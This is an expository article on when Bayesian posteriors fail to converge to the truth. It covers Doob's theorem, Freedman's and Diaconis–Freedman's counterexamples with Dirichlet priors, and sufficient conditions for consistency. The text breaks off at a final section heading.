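# The Diaconis–Freedman Inconsistency of Bayes Estimates and Ideal Bayesian Learners

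## Bayesian updating, consistency and Doob's theorem

In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a prior, which gives the probabilities of the possible answers before any data come in, and uses Bayes' theorem to turn it into a posterior, which gives their probabilities afterwards. The method is consistent if the posterior concentrates around the true answer as data accumulate. Almost any prior works for a coin or an ordinary die, but a prior can fail when the set of possibilities is richer. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman (1986) showed that with some priors that practising statisticians had proposed, the posterior can fail to converge to the truth however much data there are. Their work grew out of two papers that Freedman published in the 1960s. It seems to contradict a theorem of the American probabilist Joseph Doob, under which a Bayesian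 is certain to converge to the truth, but both results are correct.

### The coin

In the simplest setting, someone observes a sequence of independent draws from one unknown probability distribution. A parameter θ labels the candidates for that distribution. For a coin, θ is the chance of heads, a number between 0 and 1. For a six-faced die, θ is a list of six nonnegative numbers that add up to one. After n coin tosses with S heads, the observer multiplies the prior weight of each θ by θ^S (1 − θ)^(n − S), the probability of those tosses if θ is right, then divides by the total so that the posterior weights add up to one.

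Suppose a coin's true probability of heads is 0.7 and the prior is uniform over all possible biases. If 100 tosses give 70 heads, the posterior mean is 71/102, about 0.696, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the mean is 0.700 and the standard deviation about 0.005. By then the prior hardly matters. A Bayesian whose prior is equivalent to having already seen 100 tosses with only 30 heads would estimate 0.5 after the first 100 real tosses, but 0.696 after 10,000.

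The posterior is consistent at θ if, when θ is the true parameter, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ tends to one with probability one. "With probability one" allows for exceptions that have probability zero, such as a coin with bias 0.7 landing tails for ever. Consistency depends on both the prior and the true parameter, so the same prior can be consistent at one parameter and inconsistent at another.

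One obvious way to fail is to use a prior that excludes the truth. Suppose the prior is uniform over biases below 0.4 and gives no probability to the rest, while the true bias is still 0.7. The posterior then concentrates just below 0.4. Its mean is about 0.39 after 70 heads in 100 tosses, and within a ten-thousandth of 0.4 after 7,000 heads in 10,000. More data make this Bayesian more certain, but the estimate can never exceed 0.4. Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates under Possibly Incorrect Models*, proved more generally that the posterior in parametric models that may exclude the truth concentrates on what they call the pseudotrue parameters, which in this case means 0.4.

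A parameter is in the support of a prior if every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. A bias of 0.7 is outside the support of the prior just described but inside that of the uniform one. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), Freedman proved that when the observations can take only finitely many values, the posterior is consistent exactly at the parameters in the support. So a Bayesian with a coin or a die needs only a prior whose support contains the true parameter. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) sharpens this result for a die of k faces and priors that put uniformly positive mass on all reasonable sets of parameters. It shows that their posteriors concentrate near the observed proportions for every sequence of throws, even atypical ones.

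"Neighbourhood" needs a definition once the parameter is more than a number. Diaconis and Freedman use the weak-star topology, in which probability distributions converge if the averages of every bounded continuous function converge. For a die with infinitely many faces, this means looking at finitely many faces at a time. The posterior is consistent if, for any k and any margin, the posterior probability that the first k faces all have their true chances to within that margin tends to one. Diaconis and Freedman point out that this topology has the fewest open sets of any natural one, so consistency in this sense is fairly easy to achieve, which makes failure more striking. When a posterior fails, there is at least one face whose true chance it never settles on, though anybody could estimate that chance by counting how often the face comes up.

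### Doob's theorem

Locker (2009) recounts in *Doob at Lyon* that Doob lectured on martingales at a colloquium held in Lyon from 28 June to 3 July 1948. His paper came out in 1949, and the theorem is cited under either year. Doob only outlined a proof, but Miller (2018) gives a complete one in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*.

Doob's theorem rests on mild assumptions. Parameters and observations must belong to Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces, a class that includes the real line and the set of all probability distributions on it. The probability of any event must be a measurable function of the parameter, which is a mild regularity condition. Distinct parameters must also give distinct distributions of the data, a condition called identifiability, because no amount of data could separate two parameters that predict the same thing. Under these assumptions, the posterior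 is consistent at every parameter outside some null set, meaning a set to which the prior gives probability zero. The assumptions do not limit the number of dimensions. The theorem is still in regular use. For example, *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) restates it for a fixed hidden quantity that someone learns about through repeated independent observations.

The proof starts from an imaginary experiment in which nature draws θ at random from the prior, then generates the data from θ. In the coin example, after 70 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior mean under the uniform prior is 71/102. The Bayesian therefore gives the next toss probability 71/102 of landing heads, which would raise the mean to 72/103, and probability 31/102 of landing tails, which would lower it to 71/103. The average of these two means, weighted by their probabilities, is again 71/102. A sequence whose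 expected next value is always its present value is called a martingale. The posterior probability of any set of parameters is also a martingale, because a Bayesian cannot expect in advance to be persuaded in a particular direction. By the martingale convergence theorem, these probabilities converge, with probability one, to the probability the Bayesian would hold given the whole infinite sequence of data.

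Settling down is one thing and settling on the truth another. To get from one to the other, Doob's argument uses the law of large numbers. Given an infinite run of data, one can read off the long-run frequency of any event, and this equals the event's true probability. A countable list of events is enough to pin down the entire distribution, and by identifiability the distribution pins down θ. So the infinite data determine the parameter. Someone who had seen all of them would give any set of parameters probability one if it contained the truth and zero if it did not, and these are therefore the limits to which the posterior probabilities converge. (Most of the work in Miller's proof goes into showing that the route from data to parameter is a measurable function, without which the conditional probabilities in the argument would not make sense.)

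At this point "with probability one" still refers to the two-stage experiment, in which θ is random. The probability of convergence in that experiment is the prior-weighted average of the probabilities of convergence under each θ. Each of these is at most one, so the average can equal one only if they all equal one outside a null set, meaning a set of θ with prior probability zero. Miller then repeats the argument for a countable family of sets that includes arbitrarily small ones around every parameter. A countable union of null sets is null, so the theorem follows.

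The law of large numbers holds at every θ. The null set arises only when we move from the average over the prior to individual parameters. So even at a parameter where the posterior is inconsistent, someone who tallies frequencies will learn the truth from the data. Freedman's summary of the theorem is roughly that if any consistent estimates exist, the Bayes estimates are consistent for almost all parameters with respect to the prior.

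### Which parameters are in the null set?

The prior is thus both the learner's starting point and the measure of how large the set is on which the learner may fail. Diaconis and Freedman take Doob's theorem to mean that a Bayesian can be sure of converging. This is right, but only in the sense that the Bayesian's own prior gives convergence probability one. In the extreme case where the prior puts all its mass on one point, the theorem still applies, but the posterior never moves and the "negligible" set of failures contains every other point.

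Miller reports this criticism but thinks it misses the point, because a bad prior is not a flaw in the theorem. In a finite-dimensional problem, one can choose a prior whose density is positive everywhere, and then the exceptional set has zero volume in the ordinary sense. This is a good answer, but Miller grants that it does not settle whether consistency holds at any particular point, and that in infinite dimensions the set of points where consistency may fail can be very large even for a prior that seems well chosen.

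Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives an example in which the posterior is inconsistent at a single point in the support of the prior. The parameter θ ranges from 1 up to, but not including, 2, with a uniform prior. If θ is exactly 1, the observations are uniform between 0 and 1. For any other θ they are uniform between 0 and 2/θ. When the true θ is 1, every observation falls below 1, and values of θ just below 2 fit the data almost as well as the true value, because they predict an interval barely longer than 1. The true value itself has prior probability zero. After 100 observations the posterior mean is 1.98, and in the limit it is 2, at the wrong end of the range. Yet 1 is in the support of the prior, since every interval that starts there has positive probability. Consistency fails because the distribution of the data jumps at θ = 1. In smooth finite-dimensional families,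 as with the coin, consistency holds exactly on the support. In Schwartz's example, giving the point 1 any positive prior probability, however small, makes the posterior consistent there too.

According to Freedman, Doob's result is completely satisfactory if the parameter really is drawn at random from the prior. If the parameter is instead fixed and unknown, and the prior is a convenient device for computing estimates, one needs to know for which parameters the method fails.

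### A die with infinitely many faces

Now let the die have infinitely many faces, so that a throw can give any positive whole number. The parameter becomes an infinite list of chances that add up to one. Diaconis and Freedman call this the simplest natural example of a nonparametric problem, meaning that no fixed, finite list of numbers can describe the unknown. Bayes' formula works just as it does for six faces, so the posterior is clearly defined, but all the paradoxes of inconsistency already appear in this example.

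In Freedman's 1963 example, the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, where the parameter is the chance of a 1. Each later number is three-quarters as likely as the one before. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, so the true distribution is in the prior's support. With probability one, the posterior nevertheless converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. The Bayesian becomes increasingly certain that the die gives a 1 three-quarters of the time, although in the long run only a quarter of the observed throws are 1s.

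Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, describes how to build such a prior. It gives positive probability to each member of two sequences of distributions, one approaching the truth and the other approaching the wrong answer. Members of the second sequence share features with the truth, chosen so that, as data accumulate, the posterior mass within that sequence moves to later and later members, and so towards the wrong answer. Later members of the first sequence also come to fit better than earlier ones, but their prior probabilities shrink so fast that they have too little weight to match the second sequence. If these prior probabilities shrink more slowly, the posterior is consistent.

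This does not contradict Doob's theorem. Only the members of the two sequences have positive prior probability, and the posterior is consistent at each of them. The truth is the limit of one sequence but belongs to neither, so it lies in the null set.

The same failure can occur with values other than 1/4 and 3/4. Freedman proved that if the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many values, then for any wrong distribution there is a prior that has the truth in its support but whose posterior converges to that wrong distribution. This is partly because any finite number of throws gives information about only finitely many faces, while the posterior concerns the probabilities of all of them. The prior connects the faces already seen to the rest, and problems arise if it contains "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails".

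### Probability one and topological size

One has to know the truth beforehand to construct the 1963 prior, so some statisticians objected that the example showed only that one can arrange an unlucky case. Freedman's 1965 theorem refutes this objection, at least in one sense of "unlucky".

Its proof, which Kleijn sets out, uses priors simple enough to work through by hand. Let the truth be the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 again. Give prior probability 0.999 to a copy of it in which the face 20 never comes up (its small probability is spread over the other faces), and 0.001 to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. For hundreds of throws this Bayesian will probably do very well, since the near-copy is almost exactly right. But the true die gives a 20 about once in 950 throws, and the first 20 rules out the near-copy. Only the distribution with parameter 3/4 is left. It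 gives a 20 a probability of less than one in three hundred billion, but not zero, so its posterior probability becomes exactly one and stays there.

The truth is not in the support of this two-point prior, so its failure is unsurprising. The failure matters because similar priors lie arbitrarily close to any prior. These priors mix finitely many distributions, each excluding some face, with a single wrong distribution that excludes none. They can approximate any prior because ruling out a very rare face hardly changes a distribution, and the wrong distribution can have arbitrarily small weight. Priors sufficiently near these, including priors with full support, behave in almost the same way at any given sample size. Freedman used this to show that the consistent pairs of parameter and prior form a set of first category.

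A set is of first category, or meagre, if countably many closed sets without interior cover it. Such closed sets contain no open region, however small, so topologists regard meagre sets as negligible. Outside this meagre set of pairs, the expected posterior probability of any open region of distributions, however far from the truth, comes arbitrarily close to one again and again as the sample grows. The typical posterior therefore does not settle even on a wrong answer. Kleijn describes such posteriors as "placing and re-placing mass aimlessly".

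A set can have probability one and still be topologically negligible (of first category). To construct such a set in the interval from 0 to 1, we list the fractions and put an open interval around each, the first of length 1/4, the next of length 1/8, and so on. These intervals have total length at most 1/2, so the part left over has length at least 1/2. It is closed, and it has no interior because every stretch of the line contains fractions. We repeat this with intervals of total length at most 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, and take the union of the left-over parts. The union is of first category because it is a countable union of closed sets with no interior, and its length is one. A number drawn uniformly at random therefore falls in it with probability one. The numbers outside it, including all the fractions, have total length zero but are typical in the topological sense.

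The same thing happens with the infinite die. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every open set of distributions but whose posterior is consistent only on a set of first category. By Doob's theorem, that set has prior probability one, so a Bayesian who holds this prior is certain that the truth lies in a topologically negligible set. For a coin, ordinary length gives some neutral guidance on which notion of size to trust, but the space of distributions on the whole numbers is infinite-dimensional and has no such standard volume.

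A negligible set need not be empty, however. Freedman's 1963 paper also contains priors that are consistent at every distribution on the whole numbers. The Dirichlet priors, a standard family for problems of this kind, have this property.

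## How a posterior can fail to find the truth

Statisticians introduced Dirichlet priors to secure consistency, and these priors do so when used alone. Diaconis and Freedman showed that consistency can fail when a Dirichlet prior is part of a larger prior, which is how people often want to use it.

### The Dirichlet prior

A Dirichlet prior is specified by a prior guess H, which is a probability distribution, and a positive number α, the concentration, which is the number of observations the guess is worth. For any division of the possible outcomes into finitely many cells A₁, …, A_k, the unknown chances p₁, …, p_k of these cells have a joint density proportional to p₁^(αH(A₁) − 1) × … × p_k^(αH(A_k) − 1). With two cells, a guess of 1/2 for each and α = 2, both exponents are zero, which gives the uniform prior on the bias of a coin. The chance of a cell A has prior mean H(A) and variance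 H(A)(1 − H(A))/(α + 1), so a larger α keeps the cell's chance closer to the guess.

After n observations the posterior is again Dirichlet, with concentration α + n. Its mean is a weighted average of the prior guess, with weight α/(α + n), and the observed proportions, with weight n/(α + n). Suppose the guess assigns probability 1/2 to an interval, α is 10, and 70 out of 100 observations fall in the interval. The posterior mean of the interval's probability is then (5 + 70)/110, or about 0.68. With more data, the weight on the guess shrinks towards zero and the posterior mean approaches the observed proportions.

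A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet prior is always discrete, even if the guess is smooth. When α = 1, one can make such a draw by dividing up one unit of probability. A uniformly random fraction goes on a point drawn at random from the guess, a uniformly random fraction of the remainder goes on another such point, and so on without end. All the probability ends up in lumps on separate points, so observations from the distribution repeat. Under this prior, the observation after the first n is a fresh draw from the guess with probability α/(α + n), and otherwise a copy of an earlier observation.

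Measurements from a continuous distribution never repeat exactly, whereas a Dirichlet prior implies that they will. Used alone, the prior is still consistent, because the observed proportions outweigh it as data accumulate. The posterior can fail to find the truth when the absence of repeats also counts as evidence for something else.

### Data that never repeat

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes an example published in 1992 by Thomas Ferguson, who had introduced the general form of the Dirichlet prior in 1973, and his colleagues. In a simple version, the unknown is a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The Bayesian suspects that it is exactly uniform and gives that hypothesis prior probability 1/2. The other half goes to a Dirichlet prior centered on the uniform distribution, with concentration 1, to allow for all other possibilities.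 Every distribution on the interval is in the support of this prior.

Suppose the true density is 2x, so that three-quarters of the observations fall above 1/2. No two observations are ever equal, which is what should happen if the distribution is exactly uniform. Under the Dirichlet half of the prior, the second observation differs from the first with probability 1/2, the third is new again with probability 1/3, and so on, so the probability that n observations are all distinct is 1/n!. Given that they are distinct, under both halves of the prior they are independent draws from the uniform distribution, so their values, including the excess above 1/2, don't affect the comparison. The odds for "exactly uniform" are therefore n! to 1, or about 3.6 million to 1 after ten observations, and they would be the same if the true distribution were any other continuous distribution on the interval.

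Raising the concentration only delays the failure. With α = 100, the odds are about 1.5 to 1 after ten observations and about 4 × 10^16 to 1 after a hundred.

Linero gets a similar failure without the lump of prior probability on one exact distribution. The Bayesian uses a Dirichlet prior but does not know what concentration α to choose, so they put a prior on α as well and infer it from the data. If the data come from a continuous distribution, all N observations are distinct, and the likelihood of α is the product of the factors α/(α + j) for j from 0 to N − 1. This product increases with α, because repeats are rarer at higher concentrations. The posterior therefore shifts towards higher values of α, which give the prior guess more weight, whether or not the guess resembles the observations.

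How far α rises depends on the tail of its prior. Write α = tN. For large N, raising α by one adds about 1/t − log(1 + 1/t) to the log likelihood. If the prior on α is exponential, with density proportional to e^(−cα), the same step costs c. The posterior settles where gain and cost are equal:

1/t − log(1 + 1/t) = c.

The weight on the prior guess is α/(α + N), which tends to t/(1 + t). For c = 1, the solution is t ≈ 0.47, so the posterior converges to a mixture of about 32% prior guess and 68% truth. Lowering c to 0.1 raises the prior mean of the concentration α from 1 to 10, and the prior guess then makes up about 66% of the mixture.

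A half-normal prior (the right-hand half of a bell curve) has a lighter tail, and its penalty on larger values of α rises fast enough to keep α well below N. A half-Cauchy prior has such a heavy tail that the penalty for increasing α further shrinks toward zero, and α grows faster than N.

| Prior on the concentration | Most probable α after N distinct observations | Share of the prior guess in the limit |
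| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-normal with scale σ | about σ√N | 0 |
| Exponential, c = 1 | about 0.47N | 32% |
| Exponential, c = 0.1 | about 1.9N | 66% |
| Half-Cauchy | about N²/4 | 100% |

Only the half-normal prior in this table is consistent. With the half-Cauchy prior, the Bayesian ends up certain of the original guess. Ferguson's example is closely related, since giving the guess itself positive probability amounts to allowing an infinite concentration.

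Linero came across this mistake as a reviewer. The analyst had several distributions to estimate under a shared Dirichlet prior, and wanted to express ignorance about how much weight the guess deserved. The mistake is easy to make because a heavy-tailed prior on α seems like a cautious way to do that, and because learning the amount of shrinkage from the data is routine and works well in simpler hierarchical models. Linero also remarks that most people know of Diaconis and Freedman's findings but not the details, and wrongly assume that inconsistency occurs only in highly contrived cases.

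### A foil with the right tail

Throws of an infinite die do repeat, so neither of these mechanisms explains how a posterior can fail there. Freedman and Diaconis (1983) found another mechanism in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*. Their prior mixes a Dirichlet prior on the whole numbers with a lump of probability on a single wrong distribution, the foil. The foil differs from the true distribution only on the numbers from 1 to 9, and from 10 upwards the two have the same very long tail.

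For example, suppose the truth gives the number 1 probability 0.42 and each number from 2 to 9 probability 0.01, while the foil gives 9 probability 0.42 and each number from 1 to 8 probability 0.01. Under both, the probability of a number with more than k digits is 1/(2k), and multi-digit numbers of the same length are equally likely. The prior gives probability 1/2 to the foil and the other 1/2 to a Dirichlet prior with concentration 1, whose guess gives the number m probability 2^(−m).

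About 42 of the first 100 throws will be 1s, and perhaps one will be a 9. Each 1 is 42 times as likely under the truth as under the foil, so the single-digit results together are about 10^67 times as likely under the truth. If the prior compared just these two distributions, the foil's posterior probability would now be close to zero.

But the prior gives the truth itself zero probability, so the foil competes with the Dirichlet half as a whole. The comparison also depends on the largest throw, which more likely than not has over 70 digits. The foil gives any particular 71-digit number a probability of around 10^(−75). Under the Dirichlet half, a number that has not come up before must be a fresh draw from the guess, and the guess gives a 71-digit number a probability of at most 2^(−10^70), which is less than 10^(−10^69). This single throw outweighs all the evidence from the small numbers,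 and the posterior shifts to the foil. The Bayesian is now confident that the die usually gives a 9 when it gives a single digit, although the record shows dozens of 1s.

More throws do not help, because the evidence for the foil grows faster than the evidence against it. After n throws, the small numbers give a factor against the foil whose number of digits grows in proportion to n. The factor in its favour has a number of digits proportional to the largest throw, which grows roughly exponentially with n.

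This prior is less artificial than the one Freedman built in 1963. Diaconis and Freedman point out that it resembles the priors that Harold Jeffreys, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, proposed for testing hypotheses, which put some probability on one precise hypothesis and spread the rest over the alternatives. Inconsistency doesn't require such a lump of probability, however. Diaconis and Freedman also proved that a mixture of countably many Dirichlet priors can be inconsistent even though each component is consistent by itself. A mixture of finitely many consistent priors is always consistent, as is a mixture of Dirichlet priors whose concentrations have a common upper bound.

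### Finding the centre of a symmetric distribution

In Diaconis and Freedman's best-known example, the aim is to find a fixed quantity θ from repeated measurements, which looks much easier than learning a whole distribution. Each measurement is X = θ + ε, where the errors ε are independent draws from an unknown distribution. That distribution must be symmetric about zero, since otherwise one could move θ to the left and all the errors to the right by the same amount without changing the data.

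The prior on θ is standard normal. For the errors, the Bayesian draws a distribution from a Dirichlet prior and averages it with its mirror image to make it symmetric. Dalal proposed this "symmetrized Dirichlet" in 1979 for such problems. The prior guess for the error distribution is the standard Cauchy, a bell-shaped curve with density proportional to 1/(1 + x²) and tails so heavy that it has no mean. Chae (2015), in *The Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Models with Symmetric Error*, writes that before this example statisticians believed most priors worked well, apart from some abnormal cases.

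If the measurements come from a continuous distribution, then for almost any candidate value of θ, the implied errors X − θ all differ in absolute value. By the prediction rule, each error must then be a fresh draw from the guess. The likelihood of θ is therefore a product of Cauchy densities, as if the Bayesian had known that the errors were Cauchy, even though the prior was meant to leave the error distribution open.

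The posterior also has a lump of probability at the midpoint of every pair of measurements. If θ lies exactly halfway between two measurements, their errors are mirror images, which can count as a repeat under the symmetrized prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) compute the whole posterior in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location*, a companion paper that contains the proofs. As data accumulate, the midpoints dominate for some error distributions and the Cauchy part dominates for others, including the one in the counterexample.

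A simplified calculation shows the effect of the Cauchy part. Let the true θ be 0 and let each error be +2 or −2 with equal probability. Each measurement X multiplies the weight of a candidate θ by 1/(1 + (X − θ)²), which is a penalty of log(1 + (X − θ)²) on a logarithmic scale. At θ = 0 the penalty is always log 5. At θ = √3, or about 1.73, the penalty is log 1.07 for a measurement of +2 and log 14.93 for a measurement of −2, which average to log 4. By symmetry the average penalty at −√3 is also log 4, and no candidate has a lower average.

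So the true centre fits the data worse than either of two wrong ones. After 100 evenly divided measurements, each wrong centre fits better than θ = 0 by a factor of (5/4)^100, or about 5 billion. The normal prior on θ favours 0 over either of them, but only by a factor of 4.5. Because the Cauchy curve has heavy tails, a centre near one cluster, with the other cluster treated as outliers, fits better than a centre midway between them. If the errors are ±a with a > 1, the best-fitting values of θ are ±√(a² − 1).

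Whether the posterior favours +√3 or −√3 depends on chance. Each measurement of +2 multiplies the odds for +√3 by 14.93/1.07, or about 13.9, and each measurement of −2 divides them by the same factor. A surplus of five measurements on one side gives odds of about half a million to one. After 10,000 measurements the surplus is typically around 100, so the Bayesian is almost certain of one of the two wrong answers. But the surplus behaves like the surplus of heads or tails in fair coin tosses, which never stops changing sign, so the estimate keeps swinging between +1.73 and −1.73 however many measurements are made.

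Measurements that could take only two values would repeat, so the argument from distinct observations would no longer apply. The actual theorem replaces the two points with a smooth density that is symmetric about zero and vanishes outside a bounded interval. The density has three peaks. The highest is at the true centre, and the other two cause the inconsistency. For a large number of measurements, the Bayes estimate is near some nonzero value γ or near −γ, each with probability close to 1/2. The ordinary mean and median both converge to the true centre. The example is still used to test alternatives to Bayes' rule. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) proves that a modified form of updating is consistent in this example.

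The failure depends on both the true error density and the guess. If the true density rises to a single peak and then falls, the estimate is consistent even with the Cauchy guess. If the logarithm of the guess's density is concave, as it is for a normal curve, the estimate is consistent for every symmetric error density. The negative log-likelihood is then a convex function of θ, and its average is lowest at the centre of symmetry. With a normal guess and errors of ±2, for example, this average is proportional to 4 + θ², apart from a constant. Replacing the Cauchy with another member of its heavy-tailed family, the t-distributions, does not restore consistency.

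Yao (2019), in *The second coming of Cauchy*, is less impressed by the normal curve's success. If the data form two clusters, a single normal curve midway between them describes neither well, while a posterior with two peaks at least reflects the shape of the data. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020) fits weights to such peaks so that together they approximate the true distribution. That makes sense when the aim is to describe the data with a model known to be too simple. In the 1986 problem, though, the Bayesian wants to find the centre, and does not get good predictions either. Someone who has settled on +√3 must believe that measurements are distributed symmetrically about that point. In the two-point version, they would expect half of all future measurements to fall near 1.46 and 5.46, the mirror images of the two real clusters, but no measurement ever falls there.

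### Is discreteness to blame?

One objection to the location example is that the prior ruled out the truth. Dirichlet draws are discrete with probability one, but the true error distribution has a smooth density, so the prior gave probability zero to all distributions of that kind. On this view, the Bayesian's failure to find the truth is no more surprising than failing to learn a coin's bias when the prior excludes the true value.

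Diaconis and Freedman give two replies. First, the prior gives positive probability to every open set of distributions, so the true density is in its support in the standard sense. A discrete distribution with enough small point masses can be as close as one likes to a smooth one. Second, and more broadly, a Dirichlet prior gives probability zero to every particular distribution, discrete or not. Whichever distribution the posterior fails to find, someone can afterwards name a property of it that has prior probability zero, so if that were enough to dismiss a counterexample, every counterexample could be dismissed.

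Discreteness does explain how several of these failures happen, although the broader reply is right about the logic. It directly causes the failures in Ferguson's and Linero's examples, and in the location problem it turns an open-ended prior into a Cauchy one. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Estimation of the Median; Part II*, Doss found the same pattern when the errors need only have median zero and are given a Dirichlet-type prior. The estimates are consistent if the true errors are discrete but can be inconsistent if they are continuous.

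But discreteness cannot be the whole explanation, because in the foil example the truth, the foil and the Dirichlet draws are all distributions on the whole numbers. Ghosh (1998), in *Bayesian Density Estimation*, notes that switching to priors on smooth densities does not alone guarantee consistency in the location problem. He reports that the inconsistency comes instead from the loss of tail-freeness, a property that allows one to reduce an infinite-dimensional problem to a finite-dimensional one.

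Under a Dirichlet prior alone, the Bayesian's beliefs about the chances of a few cells depend only on how many observations have fallen in each, so the problem is no harder than learning the chances of an ordinary die. Adding a foil to the prior can make those beliefs depend on more than these counts, so that the exact size of the largest throw can change the Bayesian's opinion of how often the die gives a 1. The unknown θ in the location problem has the same effect, because changing θ shifts the whole distribution.

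## Which priors converge, and the dispute over choosing them

With an infinite die, a Bayesian can avoid these failures by using a prior under which the sizes of the throws above 1 give no information about the chance of a 1. Tail-free priors, which include the Dirichlet priors, have this property. Diaconis and Freedman describe the simplest of them as breaking a stick of length one. A uniformly random fraction S₁ of the stick becomes the chance of a 1, an independent uniform fraction S₂ of what is left becomes the chance of a 2, and so on through the faces in order. Since S₂ is the chance of a 2 among throws that are not 1s, estimating it is an ordinary coin problem, as is estimating each of the other fractions. If 100 throws include forty-two 1s and one 2, the posterior mean of S₁ is 43/102 and that of S₂ is 2/60, whichever higher faces the other 57 throws show.

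Freedman's general version lets the Bayesian specify the chances of the first N faces in essentially any way and breaks the stick only for the rest. The cuts must be independent, each must be able to fall in any interval between 0 and 1, and their means must add up to infinity so that none of the stick is left over. All these priors are consistent at every distribution on the whole numbers. Because N can be arbitrarily large, some of them lie arbitrarily close to any given prior. By Freedman's 1965 argument, some inconsistent priors do too. Two people can therefore agree almost exactly about the first million faces even though only one of them will find the truth.

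### Closeness in relative entropy

Schwartz found a condition that applies well beyond dice. Suppose the data come from a distribution with density p₀, and a candidate distribution has density p. The candidate's relative entropy K is the average of log(p₀/p) over data from the true distribution. By the law of large numbers, the candidate's likelihood after n observations is roughly e^(−nK) times that of the truth. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the candidate 0.6 has a relative entropy of 0.0216. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the likelihood of 0.7 is about 2.4 billion times that of 0.6.

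Schwartz proved that the posterior probability outside a neighbourhood of the truth tends to zero, with probability one, under two conditions. First, for every ε > 0, the prior must give positive probability to candidates inside the neighbourhood whose relative entropy is below ε. If this holds for every neighbourhood, the truth is in the prior's Kullback–Leibler support. Second, a statistical test must separate the truth from everything outside the neighbourhood, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly over the alternatives. Such tests always exist for weak-star neighbourhoods of a distribution, so only the first condition needs checking there.

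The proof uses the test to bound the average likelihood of the candidates outside the neighbourhood. Applying the test to successive blocks of data and averaging the results makes its errors exponentially rare, so this average falls below e^(−rn) times the likelihood of the truth, for some r > 0. On the same scale, the candidates within ε of the truth contribute at least their prior probability times about e^(−εn). If ε is small enough compared with r, their contribution eventually outweighs that of the candidates outside the neighbourhood. This holds even if their prior probability is one in a billion, because that probability stays fixed while the ratio between the two exponentials grows with n.

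Weak-star closeness gives no such protection. The near-copy in Freedman's 1965 argument has infinite relative entropy because it excludes the face 20. In the 1983 example, the foil fits poorly, with a relative entropy of 0.41 × log 42, or about 1.53. But almost every distribution drawn from the Dirichlet half of the prior has infinite relative entropy, because it gives huge numbers such tiny probabilities, so the foil is the Bayesian's best candidate by this measure.

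Schwartz also gives an example in which the candidate distributions approach the truth in a much stronger sense and the posterior can still fail. The parameter θ runs from 0 to 1/2. Its true value is 0, which makes the observations uniform between 0 and 1. For a small positive θ the density is nearly uniform, except that it drops to about e^(−1/θ) between 0 and θ. As θ shrinks, the largest difference between the probabilities that this distribution and the uniform one assign to any event goes to zero. But a fraction θ of the observations fall between 0 and θ, and each lowers the log likelihood by about 1/θ, so the relative entropy tends to 1.

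With a uniform prior on θ, the posterior nevertheless converges to the truth. After n observations, values of θ below 1/n² probably have no observations in their low stretch, so they fit almost as well as the truth does. The uniform prior gives these values probability 2/n², which is enough because the likelihood of rival values falls exponentially relative to that of the truth. If the prior density instead falls off fast enough near 0, these values have too little weight and the posterior does not converge to the truth. The uniform prior shows that Kullback–Leibler support, though sufficient for consistency, is not necessary.

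Schwartz's theorem does not apply to a raw Dirichlet prior when the data are continuous. The theorem assumes that all the distributions have densities with respect to one common measure, but Dirichlet draws are discrete, each on its own set of points. A Dirichlet prior used alone is consistent because it is tail-free.

The usual remedy is to replace each lump of probability in the Dirichlet draw with a narrow normal curve whose width is also unknown. The result is a smooth density, and the truth can then be in the Kullback–Leibler support. This can also solve the location problem. If the joint prior on the centre and the symmetric error density has the truth in its Kullback–Leibler support, the posterior concentrates around the true distribution of the measurements. That distribution has only one centre of symmetry, so the posterior for the centre concentrates around the true value, even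 when the errors have the three-peaked density for which the Cauchy guess failed.

### Rough densities and flat priors

Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, object that weak-star neighbourhoods contain many distributions that do not resemble the true one. For example, suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into a million equal cells, and the density is 2 on a randomly chosen half of them and 0 on the rest. This distribution is very close to uniform in the weak-star sense, but its Hellinger distance from uniform, which is the square root of ∫(√f − √g)², is about 0.77, where the maximum possible is about 1.41.

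Such densities can mislead even a Bayesian whose prior has the truth in its Kullback–Leibler support. Suppose the truth is uniform. If the cells are fine enough, a randomly chosen rough density is positive at all n observations with probability of about 2^(−n), and its likelihood is then 2^n times that of the truth. These factors cancel, so the average likelihood of the rough densities is about the same as that of the truth. The smooth candidates, none of which is exactly right, slowly lose posterior weight to the rough ones.

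Barron and colleagues therefore add a second requirement to Kullback–Leibler support. For each sample size n, the prior must put all but an exponentially small probability, in n, on a set of reasonably simple densities. The set is simple enough if it can be covered by a finite list of upper bounds whose length grows no faster than a certain exponential rate. When both requirements hold, the posterior probability of every Hellinger neighbourhood of the truth tends to one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks in the online notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) that assumptions like these usually make non-Bayesian methods converge as well.

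In regression, a seemingly technical choice of prior can determine whether Bayes estimates are consistent. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) considers subjects who each have an infinite list of yes-or-no characteristics ξ and a response that is normal with mean f(ξ) and variance 1, where f is unknown. The prior is a weighted mixture of infinitely many models, the kth of which lets f depend only on the first k characteristics. The estimates are consistent for every f if the prior within each model is standard normal, but if it is flat, "inconsistency is the rule". Here, as with Linero's half-Cauchy prior on the concentration, the prior that seems to assume the least fails.

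### Does the null set matter?

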